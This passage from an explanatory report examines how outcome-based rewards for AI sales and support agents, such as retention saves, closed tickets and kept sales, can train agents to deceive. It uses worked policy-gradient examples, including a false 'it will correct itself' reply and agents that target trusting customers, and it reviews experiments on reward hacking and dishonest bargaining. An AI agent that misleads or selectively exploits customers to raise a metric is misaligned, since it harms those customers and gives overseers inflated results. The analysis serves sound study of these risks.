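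The seven-day wait catches customers who immediately regret staying. It would miss a customer who stayed because an agent falsely claimed that cancelling would wipe out their stored credit, then learned the truth on day 20 and cancelled. That customer would still count as a success in the save rate. Stripe's figure for saved monthly revenue falls when a saved subscriber later cancels, so a vendor's incentive depends on which figure its contract uses.

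Stripe's save rate counts only a customer's first decision to cancel or accept an offer. If a customer leaves the cancellation page twice without deciding and accepts an offer on the third visit, Stripe records one save. If the customer cancels, reactivates and then accepts an offer, Stripe still records a failure, so winning back someone who has already left doesn't raise the save rate.

Repeating offers is easier in a conversation, where an agent can make three in two minutes. A second offer can be useful, since someone who turns down a discount because they are going abroad may be glad to pause the subscription for two months. But a fourth offer to someone who has written "please just cancel it" is pressure. If the customer accepts it, a save rate counts it the same as the pause unless the rate also accounts for the number of refusals.

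Businesses paid staff for "saves", meaning customers persuaded not to cancel, long before AI agents. AOL, then the world's largest internet provider, set its telephone staff minimum save rates and paid bonuses for meeting them. According to CBS News' *AOL Settles Cancellations Suit*, an employee who talked half of their callers out of leaving could earn tens of thousands of dollars. The New York attorney general's office said this led many employees to make cancelling difficult or ignore the request. The Florida Attorney General alleged that staff misled members about cancellation or credits to keep them, and sometimes said they would cancel an account and did not. AOL settled with New York in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online*, AOL agreed to stop offering cash incentives for saves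 in a 2007 settlement with 48 states and the District of Columbia.

These allegations and settlements show ways a save can go wrong, but not how common the behaviour was. An employee who ignored a request to cancel recorded a save even though the customer had never decided to stay. An AI agent collects no bonus, but training it on saves would make it more likely to repeat whatever it did before a customer stayed, whether it made a fair offer or failed to process the request.

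Sierra's *Lasting relationships* says that its agents use no hard sells, but calls them "pro negotiators", some of which create offers during the conversation. It reports that an agent for a travel platform increased "plan keeps" by 5 percent, with a customer satisfaction score of 4.7. Sierra doesn't say how long those members stayed or what a comparison group did, so the increase could have come from good offers or from offers that wore members down.

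A retention offer is meant to change a customer's choice, and it can leave everyone better off. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a $20 subscription because money is tight. The agent offers the same service for $12, and a year later the customer is still using it and pleased with the price. But if saves are counted after seven days, this customer is counted the same way as one who stayed out of embarrassment.

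An agent rewarded only for preventing cancellations might learn to offer everyone the deepest discount immediately, including customers who would have stayed for a smaller one. The business will therefore want to subtract the cost of discounts from the metric. Neither the business nor the vendor has as direct a reason to subtract what customers pay for subscriptions they no longer use.

### Outcomes that a database can confirm

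Agents also carry out workflows, tasks that end with a change in the business's systems, such as a new delivery address, an issued refund or a booked appointment. These outcomes are the most reliable, because the vendor doesn't have to infer from a customer's silence that they were satisfied. *Outcome-based pricing* (2026), written for telecoms companies by the consultancy Cognizant, proposes that billing software confirm each outcome in a trusted record instead of relying on the agent's report, then check that the agent contributed and that the result meets an agreed standard.

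The first check catches one failure from the support example, in which the agent writes "I have refunded the second charge" after the request has failed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, also reads the final outcome from the state of a simulated company's system, so an action doesn't count just because the agent says it was done.

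For an address change, that is nearly enough. The customer knows the right address, and the agent gains nothing by arguing for another. It could still enter the wrong one, which the customer would discover when the parcel didn't arrive. A refund is different when the business would rather not pay it. In an example from the same test, a customer is owed a refund to their card, and the agent, under pressure to keep costs down, denies it by inventing a policy about opened packages.

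A shop's agent could reach a similar result more gently by offering store credit. Suppose a customer returns a $90 coat. The agent says that a card refund takes up to ten working days and that credit is available now, and the customer takes the credit. Credit may be the better choice if both statements are true and the customer shops there every month. If the agent instead implies that credit is the only option, it costs the customer $90 in cash. In either case, the database correctly records that the agent issued $90 of credit at the customer's request, but not how the customer came to ask for it.

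If the vendor earns $1 for each completed return, it has no reason to prefer store credit to a cash refund, but if it earns a share of the revenue that the business keeps, it makes more money when a customer accepts credit.

Counts of booked appointments can also overstate the benefit to patients. In Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026), Sierra's co-founder Clay Bavor describes an agent that contacts people overdue for screening, checks nearby clinics and arranges a visit. He includes successful appointments among the results Sierra can bill for. Sierra says the agent doubled bookings, but Bavor did not say how many people had the scan. A booked slot may be too far away, outside the patient's insurance or dependent on another doctor's order, or the patient may have agreed just to end the call. The article suggests that a provider count the eligible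 patients, those reached, those who accepted a slot and those who completed the exam. The number of completed exams is much harder to raise by talking people into appointments they won't keep.

### Paying at the purchase or after refunds

For sales, the nearest equivalent of the completed exam is a purchase that the customer keeps. Suppose a shop tests two pitches for the same vacuum cleaner, each on 100 shoppers. After the honest pitch, 10 shoppers buy the vacuum and 5 percent of them return it. After the overstated pitch, which claims that the vacuum is almost silent, 13 buy it but 30 percent of them return it.

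| Pitch | Sales | Refund rate | Sales kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |
| Overstated | 13 | 30% | 9.1 |
| Overstated, fewer returns | 13 | 20% | 10.4 |

The overstated pitch makes 13 sales and the honest one makes 10, so a reward paid at purchase favours the overstated pitch. After refunds, 9.1 of the overstated pitch's sales remain and 9.5 of the honest one's, so a reward paid then favours the honest pitch. But if only 20 percent of the overstated pitch's buyers return the machine, 10.4 of its sales remain, and both rewards favour it. The two pitches tie when 13 × (1 − r) = 9.5, where r, the overstated pitch's refund rate, is about 27 percent. Below that rate, waiting for refunds doesn't change which pitch the reward favours.

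The refund rate depends on how many buyers are disappointed and how many of those return the product. Suppose half of the 13 buyers who were given the overstated claim, 6.5 on average, dislike the noise. If 60 percent of them return the vacuum cleaner, the refund rate is 30 percent. If 40 percent do, it is 20 percent, and the reward then favors overstating even though just as many buyers are disappointed. In the second case, 3.9 of the 10.4 sales kept are to people who regret buying.

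Waiting therefore helps only when the data capture buyers' regret. Liang and colleagues could tell their simulated customers how a purchase had turned out, but real buyers may not find out before the return window closes, or may decide that a $30 refund isn't worth the trip. If the agent that made the sale also handles returns, and the reward subtracts only cash refunds, the agent can keep the full reward for the sale by persuading the buyer to take store credit.

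Waiting longer before measuring the outcome catches more buyers who regret their purchase, but it also gives events unrelated to the agent more time to affect the result, which is Intercom's objection to closed revenue. For example, a buyer may return an accurately described vacuum cleaner because they lost their job.

Some bad sales produce no measurable regret, however long after the purchase one looks. Suppose the agent correctly tells a shopper that the $320 model has a carpet brush, strong suction and a five-year guarantee, but doesn't mention that it needs a $25 filter every two months. Over five years the filters cost $750, more than twice the price of the machine. A check for false claims would find none. The filter cost would have changed many buyers' minds, and someone asking for advice would expect to hear it, though many customers expect a seller to dwell on the advantages, and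 an agent that listed every drawback would be tedious and perhaps no more useful. The first filter wears out a month after a 30-day return window has closed, and the buyer may well order another without connecting the expense with the conversation.

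## Why a reward for outcomes can teach an agent to steer customers

An agent can learn to mislead customers even if nobody at the vendor or the business wants it to. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The outcome that earns the reward depends on what the customer believes and chooses.
2. The outcome, as the vendor counts it, can come apart from the customer's interest.
3. Some replies raise the count by steering the customer.
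4. Training makes the replies that raised the count more frequent, whether or not anyone intended that.

If all four premises hold for some kind of conversation, every round of training pushes the agent further towards steering customers in those conversations. Any of the premises can fail, so the argument applies only to some agents and conversations.

### A billing fault the agent cannot fix

Suppose a shop's billing software mistakenly keeps charging some customers $15 a month for a service they have cancelled, and only the accounts team can fix the error. For simplicity, the agent has two possible replies.

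The agent can hand the customer over to an employee, and 95 percent of these customers get the charge corrected. This earns a reward of 0 because the vendor's rule doesn't count an escalation as a resolution. The agent can instead falsely assure the customer that the charge will correct itself in five days. After that reply, 60 percent of customers leave for good, and each earns the agent a reward of 1. The other 40 percent write again, which earns 0. Some of them persist until they reach an employee, so 10 percent of all customers who got the false reply receive help. The false reply earns 0.6 on average.

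In its simplest form, a standard method of reinforcement learning called natural policy gradient keeps a separate probability for each reply and updates it like this:

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(η · R(x, y)) / Z

R(x, y) is the average reward for reply y in conversation x. The step size η sets how far one update moves the policy, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this update is identical to multiplicative weights, an older method that shifts weight towards the options with the highest reward.

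The odds of the false reply are its probability divided by the probability of handing over. Both replies have the same Z, so it cancels out. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.82. If the agent starts by giving the false reply in 5 percent of these conversations, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Five updates multiply the odds by e^3, about 20, and bring them to 1.06, a probability of 51 percent. Ten updates multiply them by e^6, about 403, and bring the probability above 95 percent.

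| Updates | Share of false replies | Average reward | Customers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.03 | 91% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.09 | 82% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 0.31 | 51% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.57 | 14% |

On the vendor's dashboard, the resolution rate for this fault rises from 3 to 57 percent. A smaller step size would take more updates to reach the same result. Real training is less tidy because the vendor has to estimate the average reward from a sample of conversations, and making one reply more likely also changes how likely the model is to give similar replies.

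### The customer's part in the outcome

The false reply earns its reward only because customers believe it and stop writing. Rewards for purchases, saved cancellations and refunds that a customer accepts as store credit also depend on what the customer does. The argument doesn't apply to address changes that a database confirms, because the reward there doesn't depend on the customer's response.

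*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that paid raters can be fooled too, but a model generally knows nothing about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. A customer whose behaviour sets an outcome reward has usually just spent several messages describing their situation, which lets the agent fit its steering to that person.

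### Goodhart's law in a support queue

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the idea that a count can stop reflecting what it stands for. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, and three of them help explain the billing fault. The mildest is that the measure and the goal agree only imperfectly. Some customers who go quiet have given up, and a vendor that knows roughly how many can adjust for them. The second is that a measure can agree with the goal in ordinary conditions but stop agreeing when someone pushes it to extremes. The third is causal. In a shop's old records, silence mostly follows a solved problem, because solving a problem causes silence. The false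 reply also causes silence, but without solving the problem. A vendor that checked the old records before training would find silence a good sign of success, because the old agent rarely silenced customers with false replies.

Vendors choose these measures because they usually agree with what customers want, and Goodhart's law doesn't mean that every imperfect measure fails. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this kind of failure happens. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, gave each one a true reward, and optimised the agent increasingly hard for an imperfect version of it. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so optimising an imperfect measure was usually harmless, at least in toy worlds whose faulty rewards were random mixtures.

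The gap between closed tickets and helped customers is systematic, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, then among the highest-scoring options a higher measure goes with a worse result. That could matter for a sales agent rewarded for revenue in dollars, since a few shoppers might be talked into spending a hundred times what the others spend. A closed ticket earns at most 1, which rules out such extremes, but the measure still fails in the billing fault example. If the goal is the share of customers helped, the discrepancy is +0.5 for the false reply and −0.95 for handing over, so the measure overrates the worse reply and underrates the better one.

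An average can also hide the harm. Suppose that 900 of a shop's 1,000 monthly conversations concern problems the agent can fix and 100 concern the billing fault. Training raises the share of fixable problems that the agent solves from 70 to 80 percent, so it helps 720 of those customers instead of 630. Over the ten updates above, the number of billing customers it helps falls from 91 to 14. The total rises from 721 to 734. Even a manager who knew the true total would see a small improvement, while 77 more customers a month would be left paying for a service they had cancelled.

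### When steering pays better than honesty

Suppose the agent could correct the billing fault itself, and 90 percent of customers left for good after it did. Each update would then multiply the odds of the false reply relative to the repair by e^(0.6 − 0.9), or about 0.74. A false reply that started at 5 percent would fall to about 0.3 percent after ten updates. Training would make the same lie rarer under the same reward rule.

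The best objection to the claim that steering raises the outcome count is that solving a customer's problem very reliably makes them stop writing, while a customer who has been misled often comes back. The objection holds wherever the agent has an honest reply that earns more reward than steering. It fails when the agent lacks the tool it needs, when the vendor doesn't count the honest reply, or when the truth is unwelcome, as it is to a customer who isn't owed a refund.

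Giving a customer-support agent more tools therefore reduces the problem. This helps less in sales, where an honest reply to a shopper who should buy nothing still earns a reward of 0.

An agent that can't complete a request can also steer the customer without lying. It can keep asking for more details until the customer gives up, or cast doubt on whether the request was a good idea, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do.

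### Reinforcing a mistake

Training can teach an agent to deceive even when the vendor has told it to be honest and no engineer has deliberately rewarded a lie. The update rule contains only a reply's old probability and its average reward. An instruction to be honest is part of the conversation x, so it can lower the false reply's starting probability, but it doesn't change the reward.

The false reply could also begin as a mistake. The agent might confuse the fault with a temporary hold in one conversation out of twenty. The mistake keeps customers quiet, so training makes it more common. After ten updates the agent makes it almost every time, without ever needing to plan to mislead anyone.

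*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives another way to read the same rule. Each update chooses the policy that maximizes the reward, multiplied by the step size, minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Neither part includes truthfulness. If the old policy was truthful, the penalty slows the move away from it, but after each update the penalty measures distance from the new, less truthful policy.

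Rewarding outcomes can shape an agent's behavior this way without changing the model's weights. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the language models fixed and evolved the emotions, such as anger, that a bargaining agent was told to feel on each turn. It scored each sequence of emotions by whether the buyer got a deal, how much it saved and how few rounds it took, then bred new sequences from those that scored well. Emotion wasn't part of the score, yet agents using the surviving sequences bargained better than an agent with no emotional instructions. A manager who rewrites an agent's instructions until its figures improve does something similar by hand.

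There is broader evidence that reinforcement learning raises scores in ways the designers didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3. The tasks involved software tools and no customers. The closest result on influencing a listener is in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to make a small model more persuasive to one simulated listener. The model also became more persuasive to other models it had not trained with, so its gains were not specific to that listener.

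### Planning within one reply

Training can produce the behavior in the billing example even if the agent never looks beyond the next token, the word or part of a word it is about to write. Suppose some of its false replies promise a correction "tomorrow", some "in two days" and some "in five days", and the vendor counts a conversation as resolved after 72 hours without a further message. Customers who were promised a correction "tomorrow" write again before the 72 hours are up, while many of those who were told "in five days" write again only afterward. The five-day promise therefore earns more reward and becomes more common, though the agent doesn't know about the 72-hour rule.

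An agent that plans could learn to steer customers without trying all three versions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) separates planning from improvising. A model that improvises a rhyme looks for one only when it reaches the end of the line. A model that plans represents the rhyming word early, and that representation influences the words leading up to it. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add a line rhyming with "grab it". The words "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it began the line, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the output.

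A customer-service agent could plan a reply around the reaction it wants from the customer. For example, it might praise the customer for spotting the charge early because a customer who feels looked after is more likely to accept a five-day wait. An improvising agent could write the same sentences, but only by happening to combine them. Planning makes such combinations more likely to appear, and training can then reinforce them.

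It is uncertain how common planning is among models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning towards later words in 23 models with public weights, some of them quite small. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), however, found that most of the models it tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, held information that could serve as a plan for a rhyme but did not use it, and kept relying on the last word of the previous line. According to *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), a model's internal state at the start of a reply can be used to predict features of the whole reply, such as which animal a story will be about. The predictions get less accurate in the middle of the reply and more accurate again near the end. These results concern models' plans for their own words and don't show models planning for a reader's reaction.

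Many current agents can also plan by writing out their reasoning before they reply. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave assistants a hidden sales goal. In nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 54 to 69 percent when the instructions also offered 100 points for success and told the assistant to reason about what the customer believes, wants and fears. Because both changes were made together, the rise can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

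### Learning which customers to mislead

The update rule adjusts the probabilities separately for each conversation, which includes everything the customer has written. One customer with the billing fault writes, "Sorry to bother you, I'm hopeless with bank statements." Another lists the dates of three charges and asks for a reference number.

Suppose half the customers are trusting, like the first, and 90 percent of them leave for good after the false reply. The other half are wary, and 30 percent of them leave, so the average is still 60 percent. If the agent starts by giving the false reply to 5 percent of each group, after five updates it gives that reply to 83 percent of the trusting customers and 19 percent of the wary ones. The difference comes from the rewards in the two kinds of conversation, not from any instruction to treat the groups differently.

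With these numbers, the agent would eventually mislead the wary customers too, because 0.3 is still more than the 0 it earns by handing them over. Suppose the vendor deducts 1 whenever a customer complains, to discourage bad answers. Half the wary customers complain about the false reply, and the trusting ones never do. The false reply now earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 with wary customers and 0.9 with trusting ones. After ten updates, the agent gives it to fewer than 1 percent of the wary customers and more than 99 percent of the trusting ones. Complaints fall to almost zero because the agent has stopped misleading almost all the customers who might complain, but it still misleads the trusting ones.

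This depends on the agent being able to tell trusting customers from the others. If it had to treat everyone alike and only 2 percent were trusting, the average reward for the false reply would be 0.02 × 0.9 − 0.98 × 0.2, or about −0.18, and training would discourage that reply. If the agent can recognise trusting customers, their rarity only means that it needs more conversations to learn. Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting when 2 percent of their simulated users were gullible.

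A language model may already know how to steer customers before it is trained on sales. Twelve of the 15 assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested used a customer's stated distress or money worries to push the hidden goal. Trust also increases the reward for lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found that false claims succeeded more often with simulated customers who started out trusting the agent.

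### Empty answers and repeat business

An outcome reward can be more accurate than a grader, as with the failed refund request, and this counts against the argument. Suppose the agent's third possible reply to the billing fault is a warm, well-organised apology that explains how monthly charges work but does nothing about the faulty charge. A grader who reads only the conversation might give it 0.8. The reply earns an outcome reward of only 0.1, because it doesn't satisfy customers and only 10 percent of them leave and don't come back.

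The advantage of rewarding real outcomes holds only when customers discover a bad answer before the vendor counts the result. After a password reset, the customer knows within a minute whether it worked, and a false claim of success brings them straight back. With the billing fault, they may not know until next month's statement. Timing mattered in the same way for the shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained. If customers find out too late, the false reply earns a higher reward than both the empty one and the honest one.

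Measuring repeat business could capture losses that a short count leaves out, since misled customers may shop elsewhere. Suppose handing a customer over costs the business $6 in staff time, and each customer brings in $50 of profit a year. The false reply leaves 90 percent of customers without help and handing over leaves 5 percent, so the false reply fails 85 more customers in every 100. If a share q of those 85 leave the shop, the false reply costs the business 0.85 × $50 × q, or $42.50 × q, per conversation in the first year, and saves it at most $6. The business therefore loses money on the false reply that year only if q is above about 14 percent. Counting the $15 a month that it wrongly goes on collecting would raise that threshold.

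One in seven is plausible for an online shop with many rivals, but less so for a broadband supplier whose customers have signed two-year contracts. Even where honesty is better for business, the agent learns this only if its reward counts lost customers. A reward based on whether the customer wrote again within 72 hours does not count them.

### Safety training and exploration

Developers train their models to be honest and avoid harm before vendors adapt them, which makes some of them hard to push into misleading customers. In the benchmark on conflicting incentives, several models hardly ever lied even when their instructions gave them a reason to, and two recent GPT models didn't exploit customers' worries in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. These results show that some models resist instructions, but training on outcomes keeps changing the model itself, so that resistance may not last.

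In the billing example, suppose safety training has reduced the false reply's starting probability from 5 percent to 0.01 percent. The probability then takes 16 updates to pass one half, instead of 5. A single round of safety training therefore only delays the rise of the false reply, which may be enough if the vendor stops after ten updates. Longer training needs something that keeps discouraging the false reply, such as a penalty for false statements or further safety examples mixed into the training, though these only partly worked for Williams and colleagues.

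The calculation also assumes that the agent tries the false reply. Training can reinforce only replies the agent has tried, and trying different ones is called exploration. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that this update never reduces a reply's probability to zero or raises it from zero. Language models give almost any sentence some probability, but it may be so small that the sentence never appears. If the agent gives the false reply once in 100,000 conversations on average, there is a 90 percent chance that it never does so in a training run of 10,000. In a run of a million, it almost certainly will at least once. The reply's low probability therefore protects a small vendor better than a large one that trains on all its customers' conversations.

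Experiments on other tasks suggest that exploration is a barrier to learning exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test of whether models learn to exploit a flawed reward, only two of eight models found the exploit on their own during reinforcement learning. When the models were first trained on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 percent of which showed the exploit, most learned to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, although Llama-3.1-8B's use of it stayed near zero.

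That result is a concern for customer service, where vendors can train agents to imitate old conversations between human staff and customers. If one in a hundred of those employees got rid of a difficult customer by saying "it should sort itself out", the agent will have learned that reply before it is trained on outcomes.

Once an agent has found an exploit, it tends to keep using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word-guessing games in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to find it, but after using it once they almost always used it again. They were relying on notes from earlier games, not on training. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the reward. In the billing example, that is the fifth update. If the false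 reply started at one in a million, it would be the 24th. A reply 50,000 times rarer therefore takes only about five times as long to reach that point, provided that the agent tries it often enough for the vendor to measure what it earns.

An agent may also learn the false reply in small steps. It can begin with a cautious guess, "this may correct itself". If "this should correct itself" keeps a few more customers quiet, training makes that wording more common, and "this will correct itself in five days" is then only a slight change from what the agent usually says. Williams and colleagues suspect that their models learned in roughly this way, because the models started out behaving well and explored only through random sampling. An agent is less likely to learn a deception that has no profitable steps in between. A deception that needs three false claims to support one another may earn nothing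 until all three are present, and an agent that improvises is unlikely to produce them together by chance.

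## What experiments with sales and service agents found

Researchers can test whether outcome rewards teach agents to steer customers by training an agent on what simulated customers do and comparing it with the same agent before training. Several groups have done this by updating a model's weights. Others have kept the weights fixed and either evolved the agent's instructions or only stated the company's preferred outcome in the prompt. Stating an incentive in the prompt shows how a model already behaves under pressure, but measuring what training adds requires changing the weights.

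### Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. The model received a product description from Amazon and instructions to write one paragraph that encouraged customers to buy while staying true to the description. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography; the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products, and every customer had to buy from one or the other.

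El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to imitate the one most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they did the same and also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 customers thought of the two pitches, so the model learns something about why a pitch won.

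El and Zou then compared the trained models with their untrained versions on 1,024 new products. They used a different model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each pitch involved misrepresentation, which they define as conduct that US consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. They ran everything twice, the second time with customers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country.

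| Simulated customers | Model and training | Choices won against untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
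| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% |
| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 is a gain in percentage points. Customers chose the trained Llama model 56.3 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two competing models were equal. Total sales could not have risen, because every customer had to buy. The 14.0 is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more pitches in a thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave the 6.3-point gain, with a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, while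 text feedback gave a 5.9-point gain, with the 14.0 percent rise.

A difference of three pitches in a thousand is within the range by which the grader's count varies between readings. GPT-4o read each set of pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama model's 1,024 pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of those from the model trained with text feedback, so two of the three readings showed no difference. The result was clearer with the demographic customers, where text feedback raised the average number of flagged pitches from about 25 to about 37, and the lowest count after training was higher than the highest count before it. Misrepresentation rose in all eight rows of the table, which is some reason to believe the effect is real, though several of the rises are smaller than the difference between one reading and the next.

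The grader is a weak point. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sampled pitches and raised no false alarms on the ten honest ones, but ten pitches are far too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 percent, which would be as large as the rates in the table.

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, though silicone isn't in the product description.

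Such inventions can't account for most of the extra sales. The Llama model trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points, but only 2.6 percent of its pitches were flagged. Even if those pitches had won every customer instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points. The rest of the gain must have come from something the grader did not flag, such as a livelier style or vague praise. The Qwen model trained on customers with biographies became less honest with almost no gain in sales. Its flagged pitches rose from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024, and it won barely more than half of the choices.

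In sales, neither training method consistently raised misrepresentation more than the other. With biographical customers, misrepresentation rose by an average of 31 percent after rejection fine-tuning and 27 percent after text feedback. With demographic customers, it rose by an average of 10 percent after rejection fine-tuning and 26 percent after text feedback, though the latter increase came almost entirely from the Llama model. El and Zou also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it won 58 percent of choices after rejection fine-tuning and 56 percent after text feedback. The service accepted their training job on sales but rejected the one on election material.

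ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists El and Zou's paper for 2026, with the same headline figures in its abstract. Some published criticism is about those figures. In the comments on *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post about the origin of the paper's title on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader who works as an editor mocked the abstract's "spurious precision", and another asked whether the estimates were really accurate to a decimal place. The three readings suggest that the sales estimates are not.

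### Bargaining for profit

Bargaining, unlike a one-message pitch, lets the customer push back. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, the seller might have a floor of $1, the price it could get on the open market, and the buyer a limit of $2, the price it would pay there. In each round, both sides send a message and name a price. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both earn nothing from it.

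The researchers first tested five models without training them: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model received only a role, a price limit and a short persona description. GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the agents were about their own limits, on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) through 2 (keeping quiet without misleading) to 4 (helping the other side against one's own interest). Agents that knew the other side's limit, while the other side had to guess theirs, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one bargain where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could sell a loaf of bread for as little as $1.32 told the buyer it could not go below $2.30.

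These claims weren't profitable. The better-informed agents got only 28 to 42 percent of the money at stake, although game theory predicts they should get most of it. They tended to give in to a less-informed opponent's high or low opening price.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the agent's share of the gap between the two limits, so a seller who got $1.70 for the rice received a reward of 0.7, and one who made no deal received 0. The reward did not depend on honesty. They trained sellers against an untrained buyer and buyers against an untrained seller, using two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of an update in different ways. They compared the trained agent with the original model in bargaining over the same goods with the same limits.

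In the condition the sellers trained in, the seller knows the buyer's limit, but the buyer can only guess the seller's floor. In that condition, training with GRPO raised the price by 0.35 of the gap between floor and limit, or 35 cents in the rice example, and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44. Training with CISPO raised the price by 0.47 of the gap and lowered honesty by 0.72. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, equivalent to about $2.03 for rice that the buyer could have bought elsewhere for $2. The buyer kept 63 percent of the money at stake before the seller's training and lost the equivalent of 3 percent of it afterward.

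The share of bargains that ended in a deal also fell after training, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. Each lost deal earned the seller 0, but higher prices on the remaining deals more than made up for it, so a shop using such an agent would earn more revenue from fewer sales.

Training the buyer instead lowered prices by about 0.45 of the gap and the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself, the seller's side came out ahead, the two sides made fewer deals, and in some conditions the total gain fell by as much as 14 percent of the money at stake.

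It is less clear how much of the fall in honesty is lying. In one example, the model trained to play both sides is selling a 5 kg bag of salt that the buyer can get elsewhere for $6.17. Before training, the seller says it is offering a fair price and asks for $5.50. After training, its message is almost the same, but it asks for $7.00, and the deal closes at $6.50. The judge scored the seller's honesty at 2 before training and 0 after. A 0 is the score for an outright lie about the floor, but the trained seller never mentioned its floor. Calling $7.00 fair is misleading, but the judge seems to have penalized the price as much as the wording. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the trained agent's language stays bland while its offers go past what the other side should accept.

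Most shoppers would not pay $6.50 for salt that costs $6.17 elsewhere. The untrained buyer that faced the CISPO seller made this mistake on average, but it was a model with only 8 billion parameters. Training on profit teaches a seller to exploit whatever weaknesses its buyer has. The experiment is better evidence for this than for the claim that a real shop's customers would overpay by the same amount.

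The main result held when the researchers varied the training. By default, they ranked the 16 attempts at each bargain and rewarded the rank, which amplifies small differences. When they used the plain reward instead, the drop in the buyer's honesty shrank from 0.35 to 0.30 with GRPO and from 0.36 to 0.18 with CISPO, but both drops remained statistically significant. All the evaluations used only ten kinds of cheap groceries, and the trained model ran without step-by-step reasoning.

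EvoEmo, by Long and colleagues, evolved emotional instructions for the buyer without changing the models' weights, and gave the seller none. At each turn, the buyer's prompt names one of seven emotions, for instance "You feel [angry]", and a table of probabilities determines which emotion comes next. The researchers used 20 listings from a dataset of Craigslist negotiations, with prices from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, making nine pairings.

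Each sequence of emotions earned a reward of 0 if there was no deal and otherwise

reward = buyer's savings / (1 + log of the number of rounds).

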